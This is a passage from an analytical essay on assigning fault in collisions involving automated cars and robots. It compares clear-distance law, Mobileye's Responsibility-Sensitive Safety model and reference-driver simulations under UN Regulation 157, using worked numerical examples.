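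But the formula for clear distance does not include the range of the sensors. A straight path counts as a curve of infinite radius, so $\gamma|r|$ is infinite and the robot satisfies the condition at any speed. It could drive straight through thick fog into a parked car that its sensors could not yet detect, and it would still satisfy the condition because the car was not visible. This contradicts what Mitsch and colleagues say in words, that the robot only enters places it can see. Requiring the sensor range to also exceed the stopping distance would fix this.

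Fault is harder to assign when someone steps out from a doorway. Passive orientation safety assigns it to the person, even if the robot ran into them, because they were not visible when the robot chose its path. The criterion of Bouraine and colleagues assigns it to the robot for passing the doorway at that speed.

### The distance a driver can see to be clear

Drivers have a similar duty. In Britain, The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* tells them to drive at a speed that lets them "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear". Some US states have made this an enforceable rule, called assured clear distance ahead. In *Erdman v. Mestrovich* (1951), the Ohio Supreme Court explained that this distance changes constantly as the driver moves, and extends to the limit of their vision or the nearest discernible object in their path, whichever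 is closer.

Breaking the Ohio rule is enough to make a driver negligent, as Bakshi (2024) notes in *The Court of Appeals of Ohio, Fourth District, Affirmed the Trial Court's Summary Judgment*, which discusses a pedestrian's unsuccessful lawsuit. The rule applies only if the driver hit something ahead in their path that was stationary or moving in the same direction, did not appear suddenly, and was reasonably discernible. Under *Erdman v. Mestrovich*, drivers are excused if, through no fault of their own, something enters their path and suddenly shortens the clear distance.

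Parties can dispute what counts as sudden even in daylight. A motorcyclist in Ohio was following an articulated lorry that signalled right and swung partly into the left lane to make the turn. He rode up its right side, hit the cab, and argued that the lorry had cut him off. But the lorry had been signalling for 14 seconds and had never left his line of travel, so the Ohio Court of Appeals held in *Gardner v. XPO Logistics Freight, Inc* (2024) that he had failed to keep a clear distance.

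The Ohio rule is closer to passive orientation safety than to the stricter criterion, because it requires only enough room for the driver's own car to stop. That is not always enough to prevent a collision. Suppose two cars approach each other on a single-track road at 50 km/h, and a bend hides each from the other until they are 40 metres apart. With the one-second response and the braking used earlier, each can stop in 30 metres, within the distance its driver can see. They still collide in the middle, each doing about 39 km/h. Neither driver has broken the Ohio rule, because the other car was neither stationary nor going the same way. To be passively safe, each driver would have needed to see about 76 metres ahead.

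Courts can still expect drivers to anticipate people they cannot see. Early one morning in 2016, Francis Graham was crossing a four-lane road near Pittsburgh in the dark when the traffic lights turned green. A car waiting at the line at least partly hid him from Larry Check, who was coming up beside it and drove on through the junction. Check first saw Graham from two or three metres away, and hit him. The trial judge told the jury that Check was not liable if he had responded reasonably to a sudden emergency, and the jury found for Check. In *Graham v. Check* (2020), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ordered a new trial, holding that the evidence did not justify that instruction because drivers must expect pedestrians at a junction.

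Check could see past the other car once he reached the stop line, about 16 metres from the crossing Graham was using. Check argued that an alert driver needs at least a second and a half to start braking. If that is right, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 16 metres from speeds up to about 28 km/h. Estimates of his speed ranged from 24 to 48 km/h, so he may or may not have been able to stop in time, and much depends on whether he should have slowed before Graham came into view. A programmer would have to express that duty in numbers, such as how likely it must be that an unseen pedestrian is present before the car has to slow down.

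### How much should a machine have to see?

Mitsch and colleagues treat the viewing angle $\gamma$ as a design parameter, so a manufacturer can change which collisions are its robot's fault by changing the robot's sensors. A robot with a 60-degree field of vision sees 30 degrees to each side. If someone walks into it from 45 degrees off its heading, that person is at fault. With a 120-degree field, the robot would have had to keep its distance from the same person. Removing side sensors would save the manufacturer money and shift the blame to pedestrians, who cannot tell which directions the robot can see.

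The clear distance rule does penalise a narrow view, but only on bends. At 2 metres per second, the tightest curve the corridor robot may take has a radius of 1.25 metres with a 60-degree view and 2.5 metres with a 30-degree view. This difference would hardly affect a robot that mostly drives straight along corridors.

One remedy is to require a minimum field of view. Mitsch and colleagues say that no collisions will occur if every robot and every obstacle covers the 180 degrees in front of it. With narrower views, two robots driving side by side may collide when their paths cross, and each will be blameless under its own rule but at fault under the other's. Separate lanes that both robots can detect would also prevent this. Mitsch and colleagues consider the criterion suitable for structured spaces such as streets with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is going and what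 it can observe. Hospital corridors are less structured, and distracted visitors there do not cover the full 180 degrees.

An angle alone doesn't specify range, so it would be better to base the minimum sensor coverage on how far people can move before the robot stops. Someone on foot can cover 1.7 metres while the corridor robot brakes to a stop from 2 metres per second. The robot therefore has to see about 3 metres ahead and 1.7 metres to each side of its path. About 0.4 metres is enough behind it, because the robot is moving away for most of that time. A robot that sees this whole area has about the same duties as under passive safety, and its manufacturer gains nothing by leaving out sensors.

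Some exceptions are probably fair. On a road, the driver behind can see the car in front and has a duty to keep back, so there is less reason to assign fault to the front car for a collision from that direction. This argument does not apply to a toddler beside a delivery robot. A manufacturer that wants to leave a direction without sensor coverage should have to show that the people there can see the machine and can reasonably be expected to avoid it.

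### Out of range, hidden or misclassified

A machine might fail to respond to something in its path for at least three reasons, and only two of them are limits on what it can see.

The object may have been out of range. A machine can always compensate by driving more slowly if it has an accurate estimate of its range, which falls in rain, darkness or glare. *Negligence* (Bernhard, 1956) describes a Pennsylvania driver who said he was temporarily blinded when he drove from bright sunlight into a dark tunnel. A jury found for him, but the courts held that he was negligent because he had not stopped within the clear distance. A camera can have the same trouble at a tunnel entrance, and its designers can foresee it. A car is driving too fast in these conditions if its speed is based on its usual range.

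The object may instead have been hidden behind something. Bouraine and colleagues treat the edge of a parked van like the limit of the sensors, since a person could emerge from either. The difference matters for deciding fault, because the manufacturer chose the sensors but not where the van was parked. A better camera would not see through the van, but slowing down or moving over helps. If the automated car in the earlier example passes the vans at 2.5 metres instead of 1.5, its speed limit under the strict criterion rises from 17 to about 32 km/h.

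The third possibility is that the object was in plain view and the software misclassified it. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg but never classified her as a pedestrian. A car that makes this kind of error may have been able to stop well within the distance it could see. Bouraine and colleagues guard against some of these errors by treating every object in view as one that might move, so it makes no difference if the software mistakes a person for a post. But their proof assumes that the area marked as empty is empty, so it fails if the software dismisses the person as noise.

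Passive orientation safety depends on whether the obstacle was visible, not on whether the robot recognised it, so misclassification is no excuse. Pennsylvania courts similarly ask whether a driver should have seen the pedestrian. For the crewless cargo ship with salt on its lenses, an investigator would need to know whether the salt hid the other vessel or the software failed to recognise it when it was visible in the images. If the salt hid the vessel, the ship was going too fast for what its cameras could show, but if the software would never have recognised it, slowing down would not have prevented the collision.

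## Did it break a rule of conduct that everyone could rely on?

Drivers rely on one another to follow certain rules, such as giving way to traffic with priority. Under Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, each driver is entitled to rely on others to follow these rules, and whoever breaks them just before a collision is responsible for it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the legal duty of care. They want it to agree with how people understand the law, to let cars drive assertively enough to keep traffic moving, and to be simple enough that engineers can prove a car follows it. These goals are hard to meet together. A model that always blamed the automated car would never wrongly clear it, but nobody could use it to drive. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would avoid blame but hold up traffic.

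The model has five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Never make a reckless cut-in.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and do not force it.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Most drivers would accept these rules, but a computer cannot check whether a cut-in was "reckless". The rest of RSS replaces such words with distances and braking rates.

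### Dangerous situations and proper responses

Two cars can collide only if they are close both along the road and across it. RSS defines a safe distance for each direction, and a situation is dangerous when the cars are closer than the safe distance in both. Cars travelling side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthways, but they are not in danger as long as neither drifts towards the other.

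The proper response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If one car has come too close behind another, the rear car must, after the response time $\rho$, brake at no less than a stated rate until the distance is safe again. It may accelerate a little during the response time. The front car may also brake, but not harder than a stated maximum. If a car has instead drifted towards its neighbour, it must stop moving sideways.

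Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car is responsible for a collision if it failed to respond properly at some point after the situation became dangerous, and both cars can be responsible. A front car that brakes for no reason is not responsible if it brakes no harder than the maximum rate assumed in RSS. If Zoox's vehicles stayed within that maximum, they were not responsible under RSS for the crashes in which motorcyclists ran into them, although NHTSA concluded that the vehicles had contributed to those crashes.

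The fifth rule also requires a car to take evasive action when another driver is not responding properly, if some manoeuvre would avoid the collision. The car must judge this by assuming that the other driver will carry on as before, and it may not break its duties to anyone else.

### The safe following distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the safe distance is

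$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max}}\right]_+$$

The plus sign means the distance is zero if the bracket is negative. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during the response time and must then brake at $a_{\min}$ or harder. The front car may brake at up to $a_{\max}$.

The formula describes the worst behaviour the rules allow. The front car brakes as hard as permitted, while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes as gently as permitted. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking. The third term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, $v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}}$. The front car covers $v_f^2/(2a_{\max})$ before it stops, which gives the rear car that much more room.

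This ensures that the cars are apart once they have stopped, but they must not touch before then either. RSS assumes that $a_{\min}$ is smaller than $a_{\max}$, so if the two cars are ever at the same speed, the front car will be slower from then on and the gap will shrink until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and checking those two moments is enough.

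Counting the front car's braking distance greatly shortens the required gap. Under passive safety, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs a gap of about 51 metres to every other vehicle. With the same brakes and response time, and a car in front that may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, it needs only about 6 metres to that car.

### Why somebody must have broken the rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that if all cars always respond properly, none of them collide. Any two cars start out in a safe situation. They cannot collide while it stays safe, because they would first have to come too close both lengthwise and sideways. If the situation becomes dangerous, they have only just come closer than the safe distance, which is by definition long enough for a proper response to prevent contact. The response continues until the situation is safe again or the cars have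 stopped approaching each other. The same argument then applies to every later dangerous situation.

With more than two cars, a car's response to one might conflict with its response to another. RSS prevents this by defining every response as either braking or ending sideways movement, relative to the car's own lane. A car never has to accelerate away from one vehicle and brake for another, so each pair of cars can be judged separately.

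Two cars therefore cannot collide if both comply with RSS and nothing is hidden from either of them. If they do collide when nothing was hidden, an investigator who applies RSS will always find at least one party responsible.

### The numbers decide who is at fault

Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second and $a_{\text{acc}}$ set at 2 metres per second squared. The safe gap depends heavily on the two braking rates:

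| Safe gap in metres | Leader may brake at up to 8 m/s² | Leader may brake at up to 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Follower must brake at 4 m/s² or harder | 40 | 45 |
| Follower must brake at 6 m/s² or harder | 22 | 27 |

A driver following 30 metres behind is already in a dangerous situation and should be braking if $a_{\min}$ is 4, but is doing nothing wrong if it is 6. The higher figure allows a shorter gap but requires harder braking in an emergency.

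The choice of $a_{\min}$ can also move the blame from one party to the other. Suppose a car changes lanes into a gap 30 metres ahead of another car, both travelling at 20 metres per second, and then brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind reacts after half a second, brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, and hits it at about 23 km/h. With $a_{\min}$ at 4, the cut-in left too little room, so the car that changed lanes is responsible. The driver behind may share the responsibility, since harder braking would have avoided the crash. With $a_{\min}$ at 6, the cut-in was safe, and the driver behind is solely responsible because they braked too gently.

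*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that RSS rules apply to all vehicles. The parameter values can differ, however. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a shorter response time and stronger braking for automated cars, and different values for wet or icy roads. With $a_{\min}$ at 6 and $a_{\max}$ at 8, the safe gap is 22 metres for the automated car and 36 metres for a human driver with a response time of one second, so a gap of 30 metres is too short only for the human.

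### Who sets the numbers?

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* proposes that industry and standards bodies settle the values together, probably with regulators leading the discussion. IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, has taken on part of this work. Its April 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, lists the assumptions about other road users that developers of safety models must at least consider in a set of traffic situations. According to IEEE's working group, a 2024 companion guide covers ways to find actual values or ranges. IEEE says a 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user.

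Companies with a stake in the answer have led this work. IEEE (2022) reported that Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's owner, had chaired the group for more than two years, and that an acting chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber were leading it at the time. Industry engineers know most about how cars brake, but their employers benefit from assumptions that make automated cars look less at fault. The standard excludes perception errors and, according to IEEE, does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

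Regulators have set individual numbers of this kind. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which classes any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. It also cites a German rule that lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead will slow down at no more than 10 metres per second squared. With the German figure, the safe gaps in the example are 45 and 27 metres. But each rule supplies only one number, and the following-distance formula needs four.

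### Hidden cars and pedestrians

The fourth rule, on limited visibility, is the hardest to put into numbers. Bouraine and colleagues treat every hidden spot as occupied in their work on robots. If RSS did the same, a driver could never pull out past a building that blocks the view, because an unseen car might always be coming fast enough to make it dangerous. Mobileye calculates that a car would have to stay below 1 metre per second even 5 metres from a row of parked cars if a child might run out at 10 km/h.

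Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let a car rule out certain "unreasonable situations". It may assume that hidden road users are keeping to a local speed limit, which depends on the layout and on who has priority, and that they have responded properly to the vehicles around them. In return, it must not surprise others by driving unreasonably fast where they cannot see it.

This settles the earlier case of two cars that meet at a blind bend on a single-track road, where neither driver has broken Ohio's clear-distance rule. Under RSS, both drivers are responsible. If drivers there have to expect an oncoming car at 50 km/h, each should have slowed down for it, and if they do not, each was driving unreasonably fast.

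Mobileye gives a more specific test for a pedestrian who appears from behind an obstacle. A car going no faster than a reasonable speed is not responsible if it meets two conditions. First, it did not accelerate once the pedestrian could be seen, and then braked until it stopped or hit them. Second, its average speed from the pedestrian's appearance to the collision was lower than the pedestrian's, which means it travelled a shorter distance than they did in that time. If a child runs 2 metres and the car covers 4 metres before hitting them, the car is responsible.

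A car is certain to pass this test if its stopping distance is shorter than the space it leaves beside the parked vehicles. With the response time of 0.2 seconds and the braking of 6 metres per second squared used earlier, it could drive at about 12 km/h if it left 1.5 metres, or about 24 km/h if it left 5 metres. Both speeds are much faster than 1 metre per second, but still slow for a main road.

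If drivers may rely on people they cannot see, a collision can happen for which nobody is clearly responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in the RSS paper. A car follows another at a safe distance and at the same speed. The leading driver swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. The follower could not see the stationary car and cannot swerve because there is traffic alongside, so it hits that car. The follower had kept the proper distance and was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leader had not done so, but was not involved in the collision.

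Making the follower responsible would require every driver to allow for a hidden stationary car. At 30 metres per second, even braking at 10 metres per second squared, a car needs 45 metres to stop, not counting response time, and motorway drivers commonly keep less distance than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collision can happen, even with hidden vehicles, if everyone follows the rules, so somebody did break one. A criterion could extend responsibility to any driver whose improper response made the crash possible, but in this case that driver may be several kilometres away before anyone investigates.

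### Do the verdicts match common sense?

Mobileye tried to show that they do using NHTSA's 37 types of pre-crash scenario, which were drawn from 2004 crash data and represent about 99.4 percent of crashes involving light vehicles. It covered only the types with more than one road user, and left out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects.

Many of the verdicts are what one would expect. A car that hits a slowing car ahead is responsible, and so is a car that drifts into its neighbour's lane. When a car overtakes into oncoming traffic, the verdict depends on the distance between the cars. If the overtaking driver pulls out when the oncoming car is already too close, only the overtaking driver is responsible. If the overtaking car was in the wrong lane while the oncoming car was still a safe distance away, both drivers had time to brake, and both are responsible.

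This exercise is weak evidence because Mobileye applied its own model and compared the results with its own view of common sense. Courts, insurers or ordinary drivers might have disagreed with some of the verdicts.

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model probably assigns fault differently from how people would in some right-of-way collisions. For example, a driver might ignore a stop sign and pull out in front of a car that has priority but has enough room to stop. If the second car fails to brake and hits the first, RSS makes only the second car responsible. Mobileye accepts that people would often put some of the blame on the driver who ignored the sign. It replies that RSS only needs to avoid clearing the automated car when people would blame that car, and that the automated car never takes priority that others have not given.

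This answer is reasonable for a design rule, since the automated car will be careful on either road, but it is less convincing for a fault criterion. An investigator who applied the same definition would clear both a human who ran a stop sign and an automated car that pulled out of a side road and forced others to brake.

### Can the definitions be made precise?

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) separates the parts of RSS that can be proved mathematically from those that remain informal. Each safety rule pairs a condition that a car can check immediately, such as a minimum gap, with a proper response for when the condition is about to fail. If the condition holds when the response begins, the car must come to a stop without a collision. The response must also follow the five common-sense rules, so that other drivers can rely on those rules. Hasuo compares the rules to contracts,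 in which each car meets its obligations and may assume that the others meet theirs.

Hasuo proves that the response avoids a collision when one car follows another in a single lane. The argument that it also respects the five rules is only informal, because the rules have no exact mathematical definition. The claim that a compliant car has behaved responsibly therefore rests on judgement. Each proof also covers only one traffic situation, and Hasuo expects the number of situations to be huge. Later work has concentrated on the safety proofs. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), for instance, explicitly sets the responsibility principles aside.

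Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, tried to state RSS exactly enough for software to check it. Their formalization relied heavily on "blame time", the original name for the moment when a situation becomes dangerous. They found several oddities, including a rule that a rear car in a dangerous situation must stop and never move forward again. A later version of the RSS paper requires the car to brake only until the distance is safe.

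A more serious problem is that cars sense each other with a delay. The RSS formula uses exact current speeds, so Roohi and colleagues argue informally that cars relying on slightly old measurements could follow the policy and still crash. Counting the sensing delay as part of the response time would probably solve most of this problem. In the example with a 22-metre gap, an extra 0.2 seconds raises the required gap to 28 metres.

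But if two cars have different delays, their data may still give different times for when the danger began, and therefore different answers about which car responded late. An investigator with good records from both cars could use their true positions instead. Roohi and colleagues left open whether every collision has a responsible party once delays are included.

### Starting from traffic law instead

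Mobileye chose the five rules behind RSS, whereas other researchers start from existing traffic law. In 2013, Vanholme and colleagues described an automated motorway driving system built around traffic rules, a principle they called "legal safety". Two years later, Rizaldi and Althoff argued that an automated vehicle should not be liable for a collision if it always complies with the traffic rules. They began to translate parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into formal logic so that compliance could be checked.

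Legislators wrote these rules for people, who can cope with vague words and unstated exceptions. One rule might forbid crossing a solid line, while another allows drivers to cross it to pass a broken-down vehicle. In ordinary logic, the two rules contradict each other. In 2020, Bhuiyan and colleagues checked how an automated vehicle had driven using a defeasible logic, which handles such exceptions by letting a specific rule override a general one.

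In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) expressed part of RSS in a logic of obligations and found that even a short rule can go wrong in translation. They first wrote the right-of-way rule as a duty never to proceed unless everyone else has given way. But a car sliding into a junction on a wet road cannot avoid proceeding, so the formula obliges it to make everyone else give way. They replaced this with a duty not to proceed without being granted right of way. They also gave the drivers as a group a duty to let somebody go first, because otherwise they could all wait forever.

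Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding crashes because they considered them too vague to formalise. The RSS paper defines both numerically, so the objection applies mainly to the short versions of the rules.

### Objections to the physics

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies a case that the following-distance formula misses. The formula is sound only if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. A rear car with much better brakes can run into the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the rear car at 8, and the other values are as before, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the rear car needs about 3 metres. The paper adds a correction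 for this case.

They were more concerned that nobody knows the braking rates exactly. The leader's rate depends on its tyres, any upgrades to its brakes and even the strength of the driver's leg. The follower's brakes may be worn, wet or overheated, and slopes and bends reduce how hard it can brake. If a follower on ice can count on only 1 metre per second squared, while a leader with better tyres might still brake at 8, the safe gap at 20 metres per second is about 206 metres. Always keeping such a gap would make a car useless in summer, when the roads are not icy.

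Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many narrow categories, each with its own strict limits. The proof then holds within each category, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right one. After a crash on ice, the argument would be about whether the car should have known the road was icy, rather than whether it had kept its distance.

Other researchers find the RSS distances too long for their purposes. *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a method for generating difficult test scenarios, describes them as intentionally conservative and substitutes a version based on physical limits. A driver inside the RSS distance can often still avoid a crash.

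RSS also depends on the car detecting the objects around it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot guarantee to avoid the vehicle in front if its perception system misses it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, by requiring at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. This dependence on perception matters less for deciding fault, because a car that fails to brake when its software overlooks a visible vehicle has not responded properly and is therefore responsible.

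### Crashes between other people

RSS requires each car to avoid colliding with others, but does not hold it responsible for collisions between two other vehicles. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a driver can be at fault for those as well. For example, a driver who keeps braking for no reason may cause the driver behind to brake too, and a third car may then hit the second. A driver who cuts across two lanes may startle another driver into hitting a third car.

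They support this with a result from the logic of action, that refraining from refraining is the same as doing. Refraining from something here means making sure that one does not do it when one could do otherwise. RSS allows a car not to refrain from helping to bring about a crash between others, so they conclude that it allows the car to bring one about.

Their formula, however, describes a car whose action guarantees a crash whatever anyone else does. A driver who brakes repeatedly only makes a crash more likely, since the drivers behind could avoid it by keeping a longer gap. The proof therefore supports a narrower claim of fault than the examples do, though most people would probably still blame the driver in both examples.

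The driver who swerved around the stationary car is a similar case, in which RSS leaves nobody clearly responsible. The obvious fix is to add a duty not to endanger others indirectly, but this could make a car's duties conflict, which RSS prevents by judging cars in pairs. A driver who had to protect everyone behind as well as everyone ahead might have to brake for one and keep going for another.

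## Would a careful human driver have avoided the collision?

Under RSS, a car that brakes for no reason is not responsible if someone hits it from behind, as long as it does not brake too hard. Many people would object that a careful driver would not have braked at all. The substitution test judges fault by what a careful driver would have done. An investigator runs the replay test with a reference driver model (a simulated careful human driver) in the machine's place. If the model avoids the crash, the collision was preventable and the machine was at fault. Otherwise, the machine was not at fault.

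The permitted set $\Pi$ in the replay formula then contains only this driver, so the verdict depends on how the driver behaves. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) sets out what a reference driver needs. It has to notice risk in time, because if it reacts late, machines that do the same will be excused. It needs the skill of an experienced driver in an emergency, and people must be able to understand how it works. It should not be too cautious, since a machine that had to match it would hold up traffic.

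### The drivers in UN Regulation 157

The best-known reference drivers come from UN Regulation 157 (2021), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Under the regulation, such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) explains that the regulation separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating "a skilled and attentive human driver" in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the car ahead brakes.

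Mattas and colleagues compared four driver models in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), and two of the four appear in an amendment to the regulation. One is an attentive-driver model from Japan, whose designers set its values from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. It relies on the time to collision, which is the time left before two vehicles meet if neither changes course or speed:

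$$\text{time to collision}=\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

In the version that de Gelder and Op den Camp simulated, the driver does nothing until this time falls below 2 seconds. The brakes act 0.6 seconds later. Lifting off the accelerator slows the car at 0.4 metres per second squared, but the braking then builds steadily to 7.59 metres per second squared over another 0.6 seconds. The driver never steers.

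Suppose this driver is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary car. The driver starts to respond when the time to collision falls to 2 seconds, at a distance of 28 metres, and needs about 25 metres to stop, so there is no crash. At 100 km/h, the driver starts to respond at 56 metres but needs about 76 metres to stop, and hits the car at roughly 63 km/h. The stationary car may have been in full view for much longer, but the modelled driver does not respond to it until the time to collision is 2 seconds.

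The other model in the amendment, the Fuzzy Safety Model, starts braking earlier. Fuzzy logic lets a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" be partly true. The model compares the distances to other vehicles with safe distances and grades the danger with two measures. It brakes as soon as either measure rises above zero, gently at first and harder as the danger grows. Wang and colleagues prefer this kind of model to "last-second" models as a benchmark. They say last-second models brake late to avoid emergency stops for false alarms.

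### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo built its own reference driver, called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". This driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. According to Wang and colleagues, its braking increases at a constant rate up to a maximum, much as in the Japanese model. The main difference is that Waymo bases the response time on surprise, roughly the point at which events stop matching what a driver would expect, instead of on a fixed time to collision.

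NIEON can also steer around an obstacle, so under this model a machine can be at fault for a crash that only a swerve would have avoided. Wang and colleagues call NIEON a pioneering model for combining braking and steering, but note that Waymo did not fully describe how the model generates the path for a swerve. They also found little research on how well people steer in emergencies, so it is hard to show that a competent driver would manage any particular simulated swerve.

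### How often do the simulated drivers crash?

De Gelder and Op den Camp tested four simulated drivers on traffic that drones had filmed over German motorways. They picked out 362 cut-ins in which a slower car moved in front of another with a gap of less than 2 seconds. None of the real drivers had crashed or nearly crashed, so the researchers ran each cut-in ten times with starting gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds, for a total of 3,620 runs. They treated the other two situations the same way.

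| Simulated driver | Crashes in 3,620 cut-ins | Crashes in 8,190 runs where the car ahead moved out | Crashes in 4,820 runs where the car ahead braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157's braking rule | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Attentive driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |

A machine would be excused for a collision if the model of a careful driver also crashes in the same situation. When the car ahead brakes, a machine would be excused in 27 percent of these runs under the attentive driver model and in 0.3 percent under the Fuzzy Safety Model. These percentages don't describe ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose difficult encounters and then shortened the gaps between vehicles.

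The braking rule in the first row is not meant to be a human driver. It comes from a paragraph of Regulation 157 that says which collisions the automated system must avoid, depending on the time to collision. To simulate it, de Gelder and Op den Camp had the car wait until the time to collision fell below a threshold, respond after 0.35 seconds, and brake at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed $\Delta v$, the last moment from which this response can succeed is a time to collision of

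$$0.35+\frac{\Delta v}{2\times 6}$$

At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, that is 0.77 seconds. A rule that marks the limit of what a machine must be able to do is a poor guide to when it should brake. The simulated car's time to collision fell below 1 second in 62 percent of the cut-ins.

This late braking is worst when the car ahead is slowing down, because the time to collision is calculated as if both speeds were constant. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, and the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The time to collision is infinite at first because the speeds are equal. It takes almost 1.3 seconds to fall below 2 seconds, and the attentive driver's brakes do not act for another 0.6 seconds. That driver hits the front car at a closing speed of more than 40 km/h. If the same driver had responded as soon as the front car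 began to brake, the two cars would have stopped about 9 metres apart.

In cut-ins, the attentive driver crashed more often than the braking rule, probably because its brakes take longer to reach full force. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the attentive driver needs about 1.2 seconds to avoid contact, and a car that cuts in very close leaves less time than that. Some cut-in crashes also involved a car driving into the side of the simulated one.

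RSS had the fewest crashes in all three situations. Wang and colleagues class it as a last-second model because it brakes at a fixed rate, but de Gelder and Op den Camp found that it anticipated danger earlier than the two models based on time to collision. A model that brakes at a fixed rate can still brake early, and the timing seems to have mattered more here than the fixed rate.

The study mainly tested whether investigators can safely simplify an encounter before replaying it. Regulation 157 describes a cut-in by a few numbers, such as the starting speeds, and assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed along the road. In the runs where the car ahead braked, a similar simplification missed many failures that occurred with the recorded movements. An investigator using the simplified version would therefore sometimes blame the machine after wrongly concluding that the reference driver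 could have avoided the crash. Treating a lane change as instantaneous tended to have the opposite effect, because it left the simulated driver less time, making it easier to excuse the machine. After a real crash, it is therefore better to replay the recorded movements if they exist.

### Which collisions are foreseeable and preventable?

Regulation 157 does not put a number on "reasonably foreseeable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, proposed one based on how often an encounter happens. They used 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers on a fixed route, and looked for a range of encounters $[x_L,x_U]$ that satisfies

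$$\mathbb{E}[n]\,\bigl(1-P(x\in[x_L,x_U])\bigr)=\epsilon$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[n]$ is the expected number of encounters of one type per hour, $x$ describes an encounter by its speeds, gap or braking, and $\epsilon$ is the rate of encounters outside the range. Encounters inside the range are foreseeable.

The car ahead slowed down 1,300 times in the 63 hours, or 20.6 times an hour. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 an hour, the range must cover 99.5 percent of these encounters, and it includes average braking of up to 3.0 metres per second squared. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the limit rises to 5.4. A second statistical method, designed for extreme values, gives limits of 2.3 and 3.4 for the same data and the same two values of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, average braking of 4 metres per second squared is therefore foreseeable under the first method but not under the second.

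The two values of $\epsilon$ were only illustrations, and the researchers say that a large deployment might need a much lower one. At a rate of 0.01 an hour, a thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet about a hundred "unforeseeable" encounters of each type every day. But a lower rate needs more data, roughly $1/\epsilon$ hours.

One study tested whether collisions were preventable by simulating a driver who can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and whose response time varies from run to run, with a mean of 0.92 seconds. It repeated each encounter between 7 and 100 times and counted a collision as preventable if the driver's probability of crashing was below 0.5. For example, if the car ahead loses 85 percent of its speed at an average of 5 metres per second squared, the collision is preventable when both cars start at 20 metres per second, but not when they start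 at 30.

The variation in response times is realistic, but it means that some careful drivers would avoid a collision that others would not. A natural choice is to find the machine at fault if more than half of careful drivers would have avoided the collision. Suppose a stationary obstacle appears 27 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With this spread of response times and braking at 6 metres per second squared, about 35 percent of drivers would stop in time, so the machine is excused. At 30 metres, about two-thirds would stop, so the machine is at fault. The drawback of this threshold is that it excuses a machine for collisions that a large minority of careful drivers would have avoided.

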